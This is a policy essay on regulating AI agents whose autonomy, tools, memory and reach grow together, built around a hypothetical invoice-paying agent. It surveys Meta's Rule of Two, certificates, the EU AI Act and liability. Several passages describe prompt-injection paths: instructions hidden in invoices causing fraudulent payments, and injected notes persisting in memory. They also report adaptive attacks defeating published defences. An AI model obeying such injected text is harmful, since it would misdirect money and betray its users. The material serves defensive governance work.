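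The largest gap may be inside AI companies, whose staff use agents heavily and often have access to new models first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to report on such use, even with extensive access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

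That is a legitimate concern, and METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. But readers still can't check the reasoning. Joint measures might be easier to release. Outsiders would learn a lot about exposure to risk from the share of internal sessions that combine long unattended runs, irreversible actions and old memories, and publishing that figure would probably do little to help a competitor build a better model.

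## What should be done when the measures rise together?

When several features rise together in a firm's agents, the firm can lower one feature as another rises, forbid certain combinations, set duties based on an agent's overall profile, or add features in stages after tests. For the invoice agent, banning the most dangerous combination would probably protect best against theft, while a lower payment limit would protect best against honest mistakes. Current laws and frameworks mostly treat the features one at a time, and the EU's AI Act mainly sorts AI systems by what people use them for.

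### Four responses for the invoice agent

| Response | What the wholesaler could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower one feature when another rises | Cut the payment limit when the agent's chains get longer | Requires loss estimates that few firms have |
| Forbid a combination | Require approval for payments in any session that reads outside documents and can use the bank account | Covers only the combinations someone thought of |
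| Set duties by profile | Audit the agent every month once it is high on three features | Firms may score their agents just below the threshold |
| Grant features in stages | Start with drafts, then allow payments up to $500, then up to $5,000 | A short trial can miss rare errors |

The first response is to set a budget for expected loss and offset any increase with tighter limits or better checks. In the earlier calculation, the paying agent had an expected loss of $0.50 per invoice. Suppose the wholesaler doubles the chain from 20 steps to 40, and a new memory system makes each mistake affect two tasks instead of one. The expected loss rises to $2. The wholesaler could bring it back to $0.50 with a payment limit that cuts the average loss per mistake from $1,000 to $250, or with checks that cut the share of uncaught mistakes from 10% to 2.5%. This is a sensible way to manage everyday errors,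 but it does little against an attacker who looks for the one payment that gets through.

Some firms already set duties by profile. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business automation company, scored each type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos therefore bases the agent's autonomy on the reach of each action. Under similar rules, the wholesaler's clerk would probably still approve most payments, since money is hard to get back.

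Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, took the staged approach. In October 2025, it gave two coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without access to MCP servers. It built central logging and a way to connect to approved servers before it began extending the agents to other agencies. IMDA gives no accident rates for GovTech or Dayos, so these cases show that the methods are practical but not how much harm they prevent.

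A wholesaler that copied GovTech would need to move slowly, since an agent with a serious error rate of 1% could still process a month's 300 invoices without a serious error. It should also retest the whole agent at each stage, because one new tool can be dangerous in combination with the capabilities the agent already has.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The clearest limit on combinations is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta holds that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

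- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside world

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft. Property C also includes making changes, so the rule covers attacks in which hidden instructions in an invoice trigger a fraudulent payment.

The wholesaler's paying agent has all three properties, because it reads suppliers' invoices (A), uses the bank account (B) and sends payments (C). The wholesaler could have it accept only documents from trusted senders, but a criminal might have taken over a supplier's mailbox. Without access to the bank account, the agent couldn't pay anyone. The most practical change is to have the clerk approve each payment and email before the agent sends it.

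The wholesaler could also split the work between two agents. One would read the invoice and fill in a fixed form with the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. The other would make the payment, using only the form and the account number already in the supplier database. A fraudster could then no longer redirect the money just by writing a new account number on an invoice. Instructions hidden in the invoice could still produce a false amount, so ordinary software would need to compare the amount with the purchase order.

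Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or there is another reliable check. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change is safe only if it breaks the path from the attacker's text through the private data to a harmful action.

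The exception for human approval is probably the rule's weakest part. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment. An agent could formally comply with the rule even if a tired user approved every request.

*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) called the rule the best practical advice available, given how badly other defences had performed. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although attack success rates for most had originally been reported as near zero. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. Newer models have since done better in Anthropic's tests, but those tests used attacks built for an older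 model.

Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data, for example by deleting a public web page. Meta accepted this, revised the diagram and described the rule as a minimum standard.

Persistent memory leaves another gap because Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session. An agent could read a malicious invoice on Monday, save the invoice's instructions as a note and load the note on Tuesday, in a session that would appear to have no untrusted input. The wholesaler could close this gap by treating every note based on an outside document as untrusted. The rule also doesn't limit chain length, and Meta says it isn't sufficient protection against ordinary mistakes.

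### Certificates for autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a certificate that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case" to an outside body, such as a government institute or METR. The case would present arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could then read.

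Suppose the wholesaler's drafting agent holds a certificate for level 4, where the user is an approver. If the wholesaler gave it a bank-transfer tool or moved it to a different environment, the certificate would lapse and the developer would have to apply again, perhaps through a faster process if the change was small. Certificates therefore cover autonomy together with tools and environment, which most instruments don't.

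An autonomy certificate would show how much an agent involved its user, not whether it was safe. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. They suggest using an autonomy case to support a broader safety case, which would argue that a system is safe in a particular setting.

Frequent changes to an agent are a practical problem for certificates. An MCP server can add a tool while the agent is working, which could invalidate the certificate without the wholesaler noticing. Changes to memory are even harder to handle. If each new note counted as a change, the certificate would expire every day, but if notes never counted, it would stay valid even if the agent's behaviour gradually changed. Certificates would probably work best for agents with a fixed set of tools and limited memory.

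### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by use. Annex III lists areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the wholesaler could raise all five features without its agent becoming high-risk. A much simpler system that only ranked job applicants would normally count as high-risk.

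These provisions bear most directly on the five features:

| Provision | Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Chain length, indirectly | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically |
| Article 14 | Autonomy | Human oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and people must be able to stop the system |
| Article 15 | Memory, in part | Systems that keep learning after release must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into them |
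| Article 26 | Autonomy | Deployers of high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them and generally keep logs for at least six months |
| Article 55 | None by name | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| Annex XIII | Autonomy, tool access | The European Commission considers both, among other criteria, when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk |

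Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a joint rule for deployed systems, because it links oversight to autonomy, risk and context. But it applies only to systems already classified as high-risk. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

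Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with those duties. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. It lists autonomy, long-term planning, tool use and control of physical systems among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with a model's access to tools and the level of human oversight. Signatories have to model how such sources could lead to harm, so they can consider combinations, but the Code doesn't set a limit on any combination of the five features. The Code applies to the developer of the wholesaler's model, not to the wholesaler.

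### Singapore, Berkeley and the United States

Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework mostly lists risk factors separately, such as autonomy, the scope of an agent's actions and whether people can reverse them. But it warns that access to sensitive data is riskier when an agent also has persistent memory, and that combining complex tasks with more autonomy can make a system less predictable.

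IMDA's advice on OpenClaw amounts to limiting what any one agent combines. It advises organisations to use several agents with narrow roles instead of a single "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access. It also recommends that users not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. If the wholesaler's clerk may not add a new supplier, the clerk's agent shouldn't be able to either. More generally, IMDA suggests a full governance review after major changes, such as a new model or an adjustment to the agent's autonomy.

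The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its risk profile for agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile extends a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends using six levels of autonomy, from L0 to L5, and giving each agent only the permissions it needs. It also recommends having a person check on an agent after a set period of unsupervised activity or a set number of calls to other software. These checks connect autonomy with chain length, but most of the profile's controls address one feature at a time.

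Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but criticises its controls, because an agent may already have made the important decisions by the time it reaches a threshold. Shutting down one agent also doesn't stop others to which it has delegated work. The article recommends approval before sensitive actions, limits on spending and speed, and dry runs that compare what an agent intends to do with what it is allowed to do.

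Agents do act in separate steps that a person could review, because tool calls pass through the harness, which can pause the agent before the next one. The article goes too far when it suggests otherwise, but its criticism of thresholds is fair. If the wholesaler's clerk checked the agent after every 50 calls and the agent made a wrong payment on call 15, the check would come too late. The article also promotes its author's list of 48 controls and offers no test of whether they work better.

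US standards work is at an earlier stage. *Mind The Gap* (2026) notes that NIST's existing framework doesn't define agents separately from other AI systems, although it recognises that systems can range from fully manual to fully autonomous. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has started an initiative on agent standards. On 30 April 2026, two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, published guidance that sorts agent risks into five categories, according to Openlayer's *Agentic AI Risk* (2026). The NIST framework and the guidance are voluntary for private firms.

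*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that a future US risk framework for agents should set enforceable limits on autonomy and assess whole sequences of actions. An assessor would examine how an agent revises its plans, chooses tools, changes its surroundings and updates its internal state. This approach would cover all five features together, but it is a proposal for what a framework should contain, not a finished test.

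### Mohanty's six recommendations

Mohanty argues that risk assessment should start from what agents can do, and criticises the AI Act for classifying systems by use case and sector. The invoice agent supports this criticism, since its legal category stays the same as its features grow. But use also matters, because a browser agent that books meeting rooms and one that orders medicines could have the same features and very different consequences. Classifying agents by both features and use would make more sense.

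Mohanty's first recommendation is to update risk assessment, including through a matrix that maps risk levels to agents' features and to the likelihood that harm will spread. Mohanty doesn't fill in the matrix. For the paying agent, it might look like this:

| Feature | Risk level | How harm could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High | Nobody stops a wrong payment before it reaches a supplier |
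| Tool access | High | A hidden instruction reaches the bank account and outgoing email |
| Chain length | Medium | An early misreading affects the later steps |
| Environmental reach | High | Suppliers lose income or receive money meant for others |
| Persistent memory | Medium | One false entry affects many later invoices |

A matrix like this would help a firm notice which feature had changed. But with only one row per feature, it would still treat the features separately, which is the problem it is meant to solve. It would also need rows for combinations, such as reading outside documents combined with making payments without approval.

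The other five recommendations are:

- **Voluntary commitments:** AI laboratories and major deployers would agree on basic safeguards, such as limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-stakes decisions.
- **Technical standards:** AI safety institutes would lead an open process, especially on how to identify agents and trace their actions. One executive told Mohanty that fear of antitrust investigations is holding back cooperation between companies.
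- **Observability:** developers would design agents so that investigators can reconstruct what they did.
- **User control:** users would decide what an agent can access, and what it remembers.
- **International coordination:** governments would agree on norms for agents that work across borders, though Mohanty acknowledges that some major powers oppose multilateral governance of AI.

Mohanty wants agents to have restricted access by default, with simple choices for users such as "allow once" or "always deny". Mohanty also wants users to be able to see and delete what an agent remembers, and to have a legal right to move its memory to another provider. Without that right, a user who has spent years teaching an agent may feel unable to leave.

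EU data protection law already gives people rights to see, delete and in some cases move their personal data. But the right to move data covers what a person has provided, which may not include what an agent has inferred. These rights also belong to individuals, so they wouldn't help the wholesaler export its agent's notes on suppliers' payment terms. Moving memory would also move any false or planted entries, so a new provider should treat imported memory as untrusted until someone has checked it.

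### Approval or intervention?

Many of the companies in Mohanty's interviews want people involved mainly in high-stakes decisions. They oppose human approval of every step because it loses much of the time that agents save. Some interviewees compared constant approvals to cookie pop-ups, which people dismiss without reading. The argument for approving every action is that nobody can reliably predict which step will matter.

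The evidence on approval fatigue favours asking for fewer approvals and reviewing each more carefully. Suppose 20 of the wholesaler's 300 monthly invoices involve a new supplier, a changed account number or an unusually large amount. A clerk would need five hours to spend one minute on every invoice, but only three hours and 20 minutes to spend ten minutes on each of those 20. The wholesaler could rely on software checks and the payment limit for the rest.

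Intervention works only if someone notices the problem while they can still stop or reverse it. It suits edits to a draft much better than bank transfers, which need approval beforehand if the amounts are large. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also suggests tracking how often people reject requests and how quickly they respond, since very fast approvals may mean that nobody is reading the requests. If the approval system fails or the approver can't be reached, the agent should not go ahead.

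### Who is liable?

Suppose the paying agent sends $4,000 to the wrong company. Model developers told Mohanty that responsibility should lie with whoever is closest to where the agent acts, usually the deployer. Developers can't see much of what their customers do with agents, and contracts often forbid them to look. Deployers reply that developers design the safeguards and decide how customers can use agents.

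OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) reflects the developers' position. It gives a customer's security team the job of verifying whom an agent acts for and keeping the agent within permitted bounds. IMDA also holds deployers accountable, but advises them to set out each party's obligations in a contract. A report by India's central bank suggests that regulated firms should remain liable for their customers' losses.

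It seems reasonable to hold each party responsible for the features it controls. The wholesaler chose the payment limit and removed the clerk's approval. The product's developer would be more responsible if its harness dropped an instruction to wait, as would the operator of an MCP server if it changed a tool without warning. Joint growth makes responsibility harder to assign, because a loss may happen only when an instruction is missing and the payment limit is high. The developer and the wholesaler could then each say that the other could have prevented it. Detailed logs would help establish what happened, but a court or a contract would still have to divide the cost.

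Current law leaves gaps. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software even without proof that they were careless. But it compensates only individuals, for losses such as injury, damaged property or lost personal files. The wholesaler would have to rely on its contracts or on national law to recover the $4,000.

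### Voluntary commitments or law?

Mohanty considers voluntary commitments the most practical way to set basic norms while the technology is changing quickly and companies disagree about safeguards. One senior researcher said such commitments rely on "trust me bro" rhetoric. Mohanty therefore recommends independent verification and suggests a marketplace of certified agents. This would help buyers such as the wholesaler, which can't test a developer's promises itself.

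A company can abandon a voluntary limit when a competitor gains customers by ignoring it. Certification doesn't solve this unless buyers insist on it. Buyers also have little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people, such as the suppliers who would suffer if many firms' agents failed at once. The argument for law is strongest in these cases.

Laws take longer to change. The EU's AI Act entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon of the best agents would double about nine times in that time. A law that set a threshold in hours of work could be out of date before it took effect, but a duty to keep logs, or a ban on unsupervised agents that combine Meta's three properties, would stay useful for longer. Legislators could put such rules in law and leave the numerical thresholds to standards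 that experts revise every few months.
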